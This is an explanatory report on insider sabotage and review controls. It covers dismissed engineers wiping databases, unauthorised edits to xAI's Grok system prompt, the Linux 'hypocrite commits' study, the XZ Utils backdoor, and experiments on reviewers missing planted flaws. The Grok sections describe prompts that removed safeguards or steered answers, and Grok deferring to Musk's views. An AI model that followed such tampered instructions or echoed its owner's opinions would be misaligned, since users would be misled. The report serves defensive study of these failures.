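A grand jury indicted the brothers in November 2025. The indictment attributed the deletions to Muneeb, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the arrests. On 7 May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and illegally possessing a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison at his sentencing, which the court set for 9 September. Muneeb's charges, which include computer fraud and aggravated identity theft, carry up to 45 years.

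An AI tool had a small part in the case. Prosecutors alleged that after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, the brothers asked an AI assistant how to erase system logs, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Former federal contractor convicted of wiping dozens of US government databases*. On this account, they used the assistant for advice, as they might a search engine, and did the harm through their own access. A coding agent with permission to delete databases would pose a very different risk because it could delete them itself.

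### Removing access when someone leaves

No public investigation has established which controls these three employers had, so the judgements here about what each control could have changed are inferences from the court records.

Prompt removal of access would have helped most in the Akhter case. The company chose when to hold the meeting, so it could have closed both brothers' accounts just before or during it. That would very probably have saved the databases, but it would not have protected the complainant, whose password Sohaib had looked up 17 days earlier as an employee in good standing.

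The delay between dismissing workers and removing their access has mattered in other cases too. In *United States v. Shahulhameed* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction of a Toyota contractor whose account was used to attack the company's computers within hours of his dismissal.

Makwana planted the code at Fannie Mae on the day he was dismissed, but the published accounts don't give a time for either event. Closing his account before telling him would have stopped him if he planted the code after hearing the news, but not if he guessed what was coming and acted beforehand.

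Removing Lu's access sooner would only have triggered the lockout sooner. Eaton had to find the code before disabling his account. It had 36 days between the August crash and the lockout, though prosecutors didn't say in their releases how far its engineers had got by then. Once they suspected Lu, it would have been safer to copy everything on his server, disconnect the server, and then check what he had running in production before disabling his account.

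So when an employee leaves, the organisation has to find every route into its systems that the person could use, including shared passwords, keys and automated jobs they control, and close them all, along with the person's own account, at about the moment they hear the news. It should also check what the person changed recently. If they leave on bad terms, a colleague might review their changes from the last few weeks, including any made directly on servers. A search like that at Fannie Mae would have found Makwana's code without relying on chance.

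A harmless version of Lu's lockout is common. An engineer sets up a useful nightly job under her own account, and the job stops when she leaves and somebody disables the account. Google's practice of running production jobs under service identities avoids this. It also makes a production job running under an employee's name stand out, so someone is more likely to ask what it does.

Fear of punishment is a weak control once a person has lost the job. The Akhters had already served prison sentences for similar crimes.

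### Limits on access, and a second person

Eaton had already reduced Lu's access in 2018, but he could still run code in production, which was the permission that mattered most. The reduction may have added to his grievance.

His private server is an example of how least privilege can go wrong. Limiting access to one employee prevented anyone else from misusing the server, but it also prevented them from seeing what was on it. A company can fix this by giving a second employee or a security team read-only access.

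In the other two cases, Makwana could reach 5,000 servers, and the Akhters could delete several agencies' databases in one afternoon. Limiting each account to some of the servers or one agency's data would have reduced the possible damage without necessarily preventing it. But people who maintain servers need a lot of access to do their jobs. At least one large technology company has dealt with this by moving most server administration into audited automated systems, so that few people need full control of a machine.

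Two-party review seems most relevant to Lu and Makwana, since both put code on production machines, apparently without anyone else's agreement. A written rule would not have been enough. Fannie Mae dismissed Makwana for changing settings without authorisation, so it clearly had a rule of this kind, but his technical permissions let him break it. The dismissal also gave him a motive for sabotage when he may still have had those permissions. A deployment gate like Google's would have blocked code that came from one employee's server and had never passed review, provided that the gate covered the machines in question.

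A reviewer would probably have stopped their code. A program that wipes every server or locks out the whole company is hard to justify to a colleague, and Lu's code included his initials. He and Makwana may have been careless because they expected nobody to check their code, so these cases can't show how well review works against a careful attacker.

Code review would not have stopped the Akhters, because they gave commands directly to databases and didn't need to change any code. The equivalent control is a system-enforced rule that deleting a production database takes two people. Even that would have failed if the brothers could approve each other's requests, and the episode with the password suggests they would have. The second person should therefore come from another team, or at least not be a relative. Backups that neither brother could reach would have been more dependable, because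 they don't require anyone to judge a request correctly.

### How typical these cases are

All three cases involved technical staff and a dismissal or the fear of one. Larger collections of cases show a similar pattern. The best known come from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of CERT and the US Secret Service, examined 49 cases of insider sabotage in sectors such as banking, government and telecommunications. It found that 86% of the insiders had held technical jobs and 59% no longer worked for the organisation by the time of the attack. Most had received administrator or similar access when they were hired, but fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked.

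These figures support removing access promptly, but they also show its limits. About four in ten of the saboteurs were still employed, as Lu was when he crashed the servers in August. Many of those who had left still got in through other people's accounts, shared accounts or accounts they had set up before leaving. The data are also old, covering incidents from 1996 to 2002, before most companies had pipelines or rented their servers from cloud providers.

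The percentages describe only known saboteurs, so they do not show how likely technical staff or dismissed engineers are to attack. Estimating the risk from dismissed engineers would require knowing how many engineers lost their jobs in the same years and did not attack, and the study had no such comparison group.

Court cases are an even narrower sample. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise it as deliberate and trace it to a person. The employer then has to be willing to report an employee to the police and let the public find out. Prosecutors must take the case, and the damage usually has to reach the $5,000 threshold. The Justice Department's computer crime section, which helped prosecute Lu, counts just over 180 convictions since 2020 for cybercrime of every kind, so the sabotage cases among them can only be a small part of the sabotage that happens in American companies.

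This selection over-represents clumsy attackers and dramatic damage. Lu ran his code under his own account, and the Akhters began deleting databases minutes after losing their jobs. An engineer who quietly made a system less reliable, and whose colleagues blamed a bug, would not appear in the records. Cluley recounts how Nickolas Sharp, an engineer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, helped to investigate a breach that he had committed himself. Sharp had posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded $2 million, and in 2023 he was sentenced to six years in prison.

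The sample probably also exaggerates the role of departures. When systems fail on the day an engineer leaves, investigators have an obvious suspect and motive, which they lack when an employee who seems content sabotages systems in an ordinary week.

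## Unapproved changes to Grok's instructions at xAI

Twice in 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, blamed strange answers from its chatbot, Grok, on an unapproved change to its instructions. The people responsible edited text rather than crashing servers or deleting data, as the saboteurs in the criminal cases did.

### What a system prompt does

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with a chatbot. The language model reads it along with the user's question, but the user usually doesn't see it. In its risk framework, xAI (2025) describes system prompts as high-priority instructions and counts them among its safeguards, because xAI uses them to instruct Grok to refuse help with serious crimes and not to deceive users. Anyone who can edit the prompt can therefore remove a safeguard.

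Suppose the invented shop has a chatbot whose prompt lets it offer refunds of up to 75 dollars. If an employee changes that limit to 7,500, the chatbot can offer that much in its next conversation, without anyone rebuilding a program or retraining a model. A limit in the payment code would still block the refund, which is a good reason not to rely on a prompt for important limits.

Changing the model itself takes much more work than editing its prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that the AI company Anthropic altered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had to find the parts of the model that represented the bridge and then amplify them. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output very fast, with no regard for side effects,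 would edit its prompt.

Companies use prompts for urgent repairs because they are quick to edit. Platformer cites an analysis by Drew Breunig, who found many such "hotfixes" in the 17,000-word prompt of Anthropic's Claude. xAI made one in February 2025, after Grok put Donald Trump first when users asked who deserved the death penalty. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the company added an instruction not to comment on such cases. Staff who are used to fixing embarrassing answers by editing the prompt may well see a required review of their changes as a delay.

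A prompt is a kind of setting, and Google's default policy requires review of settings as well as code. A prompt's effects are harder to predict than those of most settings, because an instruction about one subject can change answers about another. But a prompt is easier to review than code, since a colleague who can't program can read it.

### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI had just released a new model, Grok 3, which in various conversations called Musk the biggest source of misinformation. By 23 February, users had found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

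Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said an employee had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should.

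According to The Decoder, the change was reportedly missed in review before a larger update went live. This and Babuschkin's account could both be true if the employee put the line into a big update and a colleague approved the update without noticing the line. But the article quotes nobody on this point, so Babuschkin's own words are better evidence.

Babuschkin also wrote, in a post he later deleted, that xAI deliberately did not protect its prompts, so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. The post is preserved in Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. However, the prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only to keep Grok from accidentally including the prompt in its replies.

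### May 2025: South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers questions on X. For several hours, the bot kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is little evidence. It did so even when asked about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. CNBC got similar answers when it tried, so the screenshots going around were not all fake. Someone deleted many of the replies.

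xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it explained. Its statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company's existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

xAI did not say in its statement who made the change, how they got around the review, exactly what they wrote or when the company removed the instruction. Engadget noted that it also didn't say what happened to the staff involved. xAI seems to assume an employee was responsible, but its statement doesn't rule out an outsider using an employee's account. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to a "rogue employee" and included the instruction's supposed wording, but chatbots readily generate false details of this kind. Musk often shares similar claims about South Africa, which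 added to speculation that he was involved, though neither Platformer nor VentureBeat offered evidence that he was.

These gaps matter because the right fix depends on how the change was made. If someone used a stolen account, xAI needed stronger logins. If an administrator switched off the review, xAI needed to limit that power. If someone misused an emergency override, xAI needed an alarm that a colleague would answer at 3:15 in the morning.

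### No rule, an unenforced rule or a bad review

An unapproved change can reach users because the company has no rule requiring review, because the system lets people ignore the rule, or because a reviewer misses the problem. Writing a rule would help only in the first case, and better training for reviewers would help only in the last.

The evidence does not settle which of these happened in February. Babuschkin's statement is consistent with xAI having no rule requiring review, or having one that its system did not enforce. The Decoder's account suggests a bad review. In May xAI referred to its "existing" review process, but that doesn't show that the process existed three months earlier. It seems more likely that nobody reviewed the change than that a reviewer was careless, since the line was short and blunt. But a reviewer might have read it and agreed with the employee that it would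 help.

The evidence suggests that in May xAI required review of prompt changes but its system did not enforce the rule. xAI said that a review process existed and promised to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", which suggests that at least one of them could. This is xAI's own account, and the company had an interest in saying that the process was "circumvented", because that puts the blame on whoever made the change. But even on this account xAI shares the blame, since it knew after February that one person could change what Grok told the public. If it had then made it technically impossible to skip review, the May change would probably have needed a second person's agreement.

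### What became of the promises

xAI promised three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from skipping review. And it would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI's publishing of Grok's system prompts started well. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's grading of AI companies, found prompts for several Grok products in the public collection in November 2025. Of the eight companies it compared, only xAI and Anthropic published any system prompts for their main chatbots.

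But the collection had already proved incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt telling it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line did not appear in the history of the published prompts. According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*, Musk said that Grok was too eager to please and that users had manipulated it. Both could have contributed, but only the prompt line should have been visible on GitHub.

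Within days, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for statements by Musk or the company and aligned itself with them. The company changed the prompt and, as promised, posted the change on GitHub, where Willison (2025) could point to the new instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis.

The updates then stopped. The last one was in December 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026. At the end of May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on the collection, also listed the last change as six months earlier. The index still credits xAI with releasing its prompts "regularly". It seems unlikely that the prompts stayed the same in those months, given how often xAI had adjusted them before.

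It is harder to find out what happened to the added checks, because xAI did not describe them. Its December 2025 framework relies on system prompts as a safeguard, but the information security section is about preventing theft of the model and does not say who may edit a prompt. The framework also omits prompts from its list of information xAI may publish. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute still mentioned only the two unauthorised changes from 2025. This could mean that the checks worked, or that nobody outside the company heard about a later change.

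xAI says that it monitors Grok's public conversations on X and responds rapidly to risks, but it gives no response times. Grok later produced large numbers of sexualised images, including some of children, in late 2025 and early 2026. The Jerusalem Post reports that xAI said in January it had added measures against them, and that Ireland's data protection regulator opened an investigation in February. Monitoring was supposed to shorten such episodes, but xAI either missed images that were plainly visible on its own network or was slow to act on them.

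Other evidence about xAI's commitment is weaker. The Future of Life Institute gave the company an F overall and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, though xAI had not answered the institute's survey. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that a former engineer, Devin Kim, claims in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders. His allegations concern safety in general rather than the promised monitoring team.

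Two later incidents had other causes. IBTimes UK reported that in August 2026 outside users exploited a loophole to make Grok post offensive messages. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reports that in November a flaw in the coding agent Grok Build leaked data from thousands of users, including the company itself, by then called SpaceXSI. Requiring a second person to approve prompt changes would not have prevented the August incident, and probably would not have prevented the leak.

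### Public prompts as a control

Publishing a prompt can help people detect a bad change after release but does not prevent one. xAI invited public comments on changes but did not ask the public to approve them before they took effect.

Publishing the prompt is most useful for changes that are hard to notice, like the one in February. An answer that leaves out certain sources looks normal, so a user who saw only the answer might never suspect an instruction behind it. In May the answers were so absurd that people could tell something was wrong without reading the prompt. A public copy would have shown what the instruction said, but only after Grok had given some of the answers.

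All this assumes that the public copy matches the prompt in use. Willison called xAI's manual updating inadequate and recommended that the collection update itself whenever the company deploys a new prompt. Automatic updates matter even more for unauthorised changes than for changes staff forget to publish. If staff copy prompts to GitHub by hand, someone who skips the review can also skip the copying, and the public version won't show the change.

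To prevent such changes, xAI would need to keep its prompts in a repository that requires a second person's approval, and have a deployment gate block any text from elsewhere. It could also automatically test each new prompt on a few hundred ordinary questions. This test would very likely have caught the May change, because an answer about a baseball salary should not mention South Africa. It would have missed the February change unless the questions included one about Musk or Trump.

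None of these measures stops a company that wants the change. In April 2025 The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, and suspected a deliberate adjustment. The effect closely resembled that of the prompt line xAI had disowned in February. If xAI's leaders had approved the change, two-party review would have let it through, because such review only guards against a single employee acting against the company's wishes. Publishing the prompt could help users detect such a change, but not if xAI had made it by retraining the model, because the prompt would have stayed the same.

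## Whether human reviewers catch deliberate harm: the Linux kernel study and XZ Utils

Two-party review prevents harm only if the second person notices that something is wrong. To test whether reviewers do, one team of researchers sent flawed changes to a real project without telling its reviewers, and others asked volunteers to review code with planted flaws.

### Four test patches for the Linux kernel

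The kernel is the central part of the Linux operating system, which runs most web servers. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, by emailing it to a public mailing list. The maintainer of the part it changes then decides whether to accept it.

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota submitted patches through this process as an experiment, using two false names, one of them James Bond. The patches were supposed to contain deliberate flaws. Wu and Lu called such patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a change saved in a repository) and wrote a paper on how feasible it is to get vulnerabilities into open-source software this way.

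Accounts differ on how many flawed patches passed review. The paper presented an accepted patch as flawed, but the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that reviewers stopped all four patches in the study. The best evidence is the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), an audit by senior kernel developers that follows each patch through the public emails.

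Three of the patches contained real flaws, and maintainers accepted none of them. One was a copy of an earlier bad patch, and maintainers quickly recognised it as invalid. A reviewer replied to another within five hours, explaining the mistake and suggesting corrections, which the researchers ignored. The maintainer replied to the third after six days and explained what was wrong with it, and the submitter apologised.

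A maintainer accepted the remaining patch, but it was harmless. The researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked, so their attempt to write a bad change produced a valid one. They asked about it after it was accepted and were told it was fine. The board could not explain why the researchers still called it incorrect in their paper.

A fifth patch came from the James Bond account, apparently by accident. The researchers said it was an honest fix sent from a computer still set up with the false name. The maintainer ignored it because kernel developers had by then realised the name was false.

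So no deliberately flawed patches passed review. The university's statement is slightly inaccurate, because the valid patch did enter a kernel repository. It stayed there until April 2021, when a maintainer asked for its removal because the project does not accept code from people who hide their identity.

The board concluded that the review process had "worked as intended". The university confirmed the audit's findings, apart from one missing email address. But the test included only three patches, and reviewers who missed half of all such patches would still stop three in a row one time in eight. The test was also easier than a real attack would be, since one patch repeated a known mistake and one of the names came from a spy film. The maintainers did not always reject the patches because of the planted bugs, according to an account by the Linux news site LWN quoted in Slashdot's *Linux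 Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. When they rejected a patch for another reason, they prevented the harm without detecting it.

### One in seven honest patches was wrong

The audit also produced a much larger set of evidence. In April 2021 researchers at the university sent the kernel developers a few more poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, thought the experiment had resumed. He asked the community to stop accepting patches from the university and to review all those it had already accepted.

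The new patches turned out to have been submitted in good faith but were of poor quality. By then, developers had begun checking 435 earlier commits, most of them bug fixes from the previous three years. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 people whom the board thanked for helping.

They found 349 of the commits correct. Another 39 still needed fixing or removal, and 25 had been wrong when accepted, but other developers had since fixed them. Most of the rest no longer mattered or were made before the research group existed. So about one in seven of the commits was wrong, although its author had meant well and a maintainer had approved it.

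This is better evidence about ordinary review than the four test patches, but it doesn't give a detection rate, which would require knowing how many other flawed patches from the same people the maintainers had rejected. Many of the errors may also have been harmless. Still, the process that stopped every deliberately flawed patch in a small test had let dozens of accidental errors through, so luck and the quality of the test patches probably explain much of the test result.

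### The dispute over consent

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, accepted the paper in November 2020. The next day Sarah Jamie Lewis raised concerns about its ethics, and on 1 December she and other researchers wrote to the conference. According to the audit's timeline, the university's ethics board seems to have exempted the study from its rules only in December, four months after the researchers sent the patches.

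Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on 26 April 2021. In an open letter, reported in Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*, the researchers apologised for experimenting on maintainers without their knowledge or permission. The university called the project "inappropriately designed".

The board was especially angry about the patch whose reviewer had suggested corrections, because the reviewer thought he was teaching a beginner and reviewers' time is the kernel project's scarcest resource. One of the researchers who had complained to the conference similarly argued on LWN that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm, and that academics are not entitled to decide for themselves when it is justified.

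Another commenter there thought the outrage was exaggerated. He pointed out that companies routinely send their employees fake phishing emails to see who clicks, and that a real attacker would not publish a paper afterwards. Someone replied that a senior person approves the fake emails, and that employees usually agree to such monitoring as a condition of their job.

A better test could work more like a phishing exercise. A project's leaders could agree to it in advance without telling individual reviewers when it would happen, and someone could stand by to block any test change a reviewer approved. This would be easier in a company than in a volunteer project, because a company pays its reviewers for their time.

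### Experiments with volunteers

In code review experiments, reviewers usually know they are in a study but not exactly what it is about. In one such experiment, published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

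In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested a larger group on a smaller task. Their 146 participants, most of whom worked as developers, reviewed about 140 lines of code for a system that lets employees buy extra holiday. The researchers used two versions of the code and planted one vulnerability in each. In both, the program accepted user input without checking it.

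For 80 participants, the flaw let an attacker insert commands into a database query. This is a textbook mistake, and 52 people (65%) found it. The other 66 got code that accepted a negative number of days, so an employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money instead of paying. Only 14 (21%) noticed. A reviewer needs no special security knowledge to see this problem, but it doesn't look like the examples in textbooks.

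The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without describing it, and asked those who had missed it to look again. Twenty more people found it. The remaining 60 never did, and 45 of those had reviewed the version with the negative number.

Participants' explanations suggest that many had been looking for something other than vulnerabilities. One wrote, "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices". The code also contained an ordinary bug to check whether participants were making an effort. Just over half found it, but they were not significantly more likely than the rest to find the vulnerability. Low effort alone therefore doesn't explain the results.

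### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

In a follow-up experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an instruction given at the start would help. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code that registered new website users. The code had two vulnerabilities. It logged the user's password in readable form when something went wrong, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

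The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. The first got no special instructions. The second heard that the researchers were interested in security problems. The other two got the same message and a checklist, which had 22 questions for one group and only the seven relevant to this code for the other.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
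|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction clearly raised detection. The checklists made no significant further difference, even though both included questions that pointed to the two flaws.

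Braz and colleagues summarise the effect as making detection "eight times" more likely, but this figure is a ratio of odds, not of detection rates. The odds are the number of reviewers who found a flaw for each one who missed it. The share of reviewers who found the flaw rose about threefold for the outdated method and fifteenfold for the logged password. The fifteenfold figure is uncertain because only one person in the first group found that flaw.

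Adding a sentence to a review page takes almost no effort, so an organisation has little reason not to do it. The participants read the instruction once, just before a single review, so it is unclear how long the effect would last. An engineer who sees the same sentence above every change may stop noticing it within a month. The published results also give detection rates but no false alarm rate, and the 2013 experiment gives some reason to expect that suspicious reviewers would raise more false alarms.

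*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) found that most companies expect developers to consider security when they review code but do not train them for it. In the experiment, some people in the group without instructions said that finding security flaws was not their responsibility, and one assumed that someone else would do a separate security check. If a company's security team is also relying on reviewers to find these flaws, nobody may be checking for them.

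The experiments may understate or overstate how well reviewers do at work. People reviewing code for their own employer have more at stake and know the system better, so they may do better than volunteers looking at an unfamiliar program. But the volunteers had a short change to read and no queue of others waiting. Participants also chose whether to take part and whether to finish. In the follow-up experiment, 165 of the 522 people who opened the link completed every step, and they may have been unusually conscientious.

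Records from real projects also suggest that reviewers miss many vulnerabilities, though less precisely than the experiments do. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), who studied code reviews in Google's Chromium OS, note that many open-source projects with mandatory review still release a large number of vulnerabilities. Braz and colleagues cite earlier research in which only about 1% of review comments in the related Chromium project concerned possible security flaws. They also cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that review reduces security bugs. These findings are compatible, because review can remove some vulnerabilities and miss many others.

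### Why accidental flaws are only indirect evidence

Researchers planted the flaws in the volunteer experiments but modelled them on common mistakes. An attacker might write something quite different, so the detection rates do not apply directly to sabotage.

Kernel developers argued about this after the Minnesota affair. viro (2021), in *An update on the UMN affair*, a comment on LWN's coverage, asked why anyone would expect malicious intent to leave recognisable traces that made a patch easier to catch than an innocent bug. PengZheng (2021), in *An update on the UMN affair*, another comment, suggested that malicious patches could be much harder to detect. Neither comment offered measurements, but PengZheng's suggestion is plausible because an attacker, unlike a programmer who makes an honest mistake, can choose what to change and when, and can discard any attempt that looks too obvious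 before a reviewer sees it.

Some deliberate harm is easier to spot than a mistake, though, as Davis Lu's lockout code at Eaton would have been. By contrast, the negative number of holiday days looks like an oversight even after someone points it out, and reviewers can't tell from the code whether the author intended it.

A detection rate for accidental flaws therefore probably overstates how often reviewers would catch a careful attacker and understates how often they would catch a careless one. For a careful attacker, the 21% of reviewers who noticed the negative number is a better starting estimate than the 65% who recognised the textbook flaw, and the true figure may well be lower.

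Adding a second reviewer helps less than it might seem. If each has a 21% chance of noticing a flaw, and their chances are independent, at least one will notice it 38% of the time. In practice the figure is likely to be lower, because colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things, and each may relax because the other is also checking.

### XZ Utils: the attacker as maintainer

In the Linux study, a stranger proposed changes to an honest reviewer, but the attacker in the 2024 XZ Utils case had become one of the people who approved changes.

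XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs included in almost every version of Linux. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it mostly alone for more than a decade. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him patches, many of them useful. During 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to let someone else take over. Investigators later suspected that these accounts and Tan's belonged to the same operation. Collin replied that the work was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He added that Tan might take a bigger role.

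By early 2023 Tan could add changes to the project directly and publish new versions. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a backdoor. On affected machines, it would have let anyone with a certain secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The version reached test editions of several Linux systems, including Debian and Fedora, but few of the stable editions that companies run on their servers.

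Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring its speed on a test machine when he noticed that SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processing power and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, found the backdoor and announced it on 29 March 2024, five weeks after its release. The makers of the affected systems went back to older versions of XZ Utils. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

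Freund wasn't reviewing XZ Utils and had no role in the project. Another engineer could easily have put up with the half-second delay or blamed it on something else. The case supports staged release, because Freund found the backdoor while it was mostly in test editions, but a backdoor that caused less delay might have reached the stable editions.

A rule that every change needs two trusted people would have made less difference than it seems. Tan would have counted as one of them under SLSA's definition, leaving Collin as the only honest reviewer. Collin would have been checking the work of someone who had taken over much of his workload and whose work over two years had mostly been good.

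It is reasonable for a tired maintainer to check a helpful colleague like Tan less closely than a stranger. Reviewing everything carefully would have taken the time that Tan's help was supposed to save, and the project might have stopped if Collin had refused to approve changes he didn't fully understand. A second approval from Collin would therefore have mostly reflected his existing trust in Tan. A patient attacker could also supply the second reviewer, because a project with a single maintainer is likely to welcome almost any competent volunteer.

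A review by someone who didn't depend on Tan would have been more useful. Companies that rely on such projects could pay for such reviews, for example by having an engineer from outside the project read each new version before they adopt it. The experiments suggest that this engineer would still miss a lot, but they would have time set aside for the work and no personal reason to approve the release.

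A company's own code is better protected against this kind of attack because an employer usually knows who its engineers are and can choose reviewers from a larger group. An employee can still earn trust for years before misusing it, and colleagues will tend to check a respected senior engineer's code less carefully than a new engineer's. Assigning reviewers at random, instead of letting engineers choose their own, reduces a trusted employee's advantage a little.

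### More code for the same reviewers

AI tools let engineers produce more code, but their colleagues have no more time to review it. Suppose each engineer at the invented shop submits two changes a day, and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Each engineer then spends an average of 40 minutes a day on reviews. If coding agents raise the number of changes to six, reviewing them as carefully takes two hours. If the engineers still spend only 40 minutes, each change gets less than seven minutes.

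The most widely quoted figures on this come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams. In July 2025 it reported on data from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes than those that used it little. AI use was also associated with a 154% increase in average change size and a 91% increase in review time.

These are correlations among customers of Faros, which sells a product for managing the problem it describes. Teams that adopted AI early may already have differed from the others. A few enormous changes, such as generated files that nobody needs to read line by line, can also raise the average size. The figure for review time is the most ambiguous, because a longer review could mean that the reviewer read more carefully or that the change sat in a queue before someone approved it at a glance. None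 of the figures shows whether reviewers missed more harmful changes than before.

Some independent evidence suggests that reviewers pay less attention to each file in larger changes. A study of 219,476 proposed changes in 138 projects, summarised in Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), found that the number of comments falls by around 16% with each successive file. If that rate holds throughout, the tenth file gets about a fifth as many comments as the first. Part of the decline may be harmless, since a reviewer who has explained a problem once need not repeat the comment. But the data predate the widespread use of coding agents, so reviewers were already giving later files less attention when people wrote the changes by hand.

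Merges without any review are the easiest failure to measure, because the repository records whether anyone approved each change. A company can also have the system block them. But if it does so without giving people time to review, some of these changes will get reflexive approvals instead, and the number of unreviewed merges will fall without any improvement in security.

Reflexive approval is much harder to measure. Approving a 900-line change in two seconds is suspicious, but approval time is an unreliable measure because some changes only correct a spelling mistake, and a reviewer may read a change carefully before opening the approval page. The number of comments is also unreliable, since good code may need none. The most direct measurement would be a test with planted flaws, authorised in advance. Such authorisation could have avoided the dispute between the kernel developers and the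 University of Minnesota.

Approving a change without really reading it is riskier when an AI agent wrote it, because the engineer who submitted it may not have read it either. Smaller changes would help, as would a daily limit on how many an agent may submit. Some companies use AI reviewers for part of the reading.

### Deterrence and the record

Supporters of review reply that it can be worthwhile without catching most harmful changes, because it forces an attacker to show the change to a colleague and leaves a record of who wrote and approved it. An employee who would lose her job if caught may be deterred by even a one-in-five chance of detection.

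Both cases strongly support keeping records of who made each change. When the kernel developers stopped trusting the university, they could list every commit its researchers had made and check them within two weeks. The XZ Utils project could likewise go back through everything Tan had contributed. Without those records, the only safe response would have been to distrust the whole program.

Deterrence is less dependable, since "Jia Tan" could disappear without consequences, and so could "James Bond".

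Deterrence also requires reviewers to recognise the change as an attack. The kernel reviewers who rejected the three flawed patches thought they were ordinary mistakes. They explained the errors politely, and one offered to help with a better version. A dishonest employee who gets the same response loses only a few hours' work and can try again. To create a real risk of being caught, someone would have to track rejected changes over time and notice when one person keeps making unusually dangerous mistakes. That would sometimes put an honest but careless engineer under suspicion, as happened to the Minnesota researchers whose patches in April 2021 were poor but not malicious.

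## Automatic detection of backdoored changes: the Lily experiment and AI reviewers

Programs can check every change, however many arrive, and they check a trusted colleague's code as strictly as anyone else's. But most of the checks that companies run look for mistakes, and a backdoor works as its author intended.

### What ordinary checks look for

The invented shop's automated tests might confirm that a clerk can refund 75 dollars but not 76. Suppose an insider adds a line that lifts the limit whenever a customer's complaint contains a certain phrase. Every test still passes, because none of them includes the phrase.

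Static analysis examines code without running it and looks for patterns that have caused trouble before, such as a database query that contains unchecked user input. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, who work on security at the monitoring software company Datadog, write in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that static analysis tools mainly catch known bad patterns and do not account for intent. They point out that a legitimate change to access permissions can look the same as an abuse of those permissions.

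Secret scanners search for passwords and access keys that engineers left in the code by accident. Some backdoors are built-in passwords, and a scanner may find a few of those, but most contain nothing that looks like a key. If a backdoor passes the tests and a colleague approves it by mistake, it also satisfies the written release rules.

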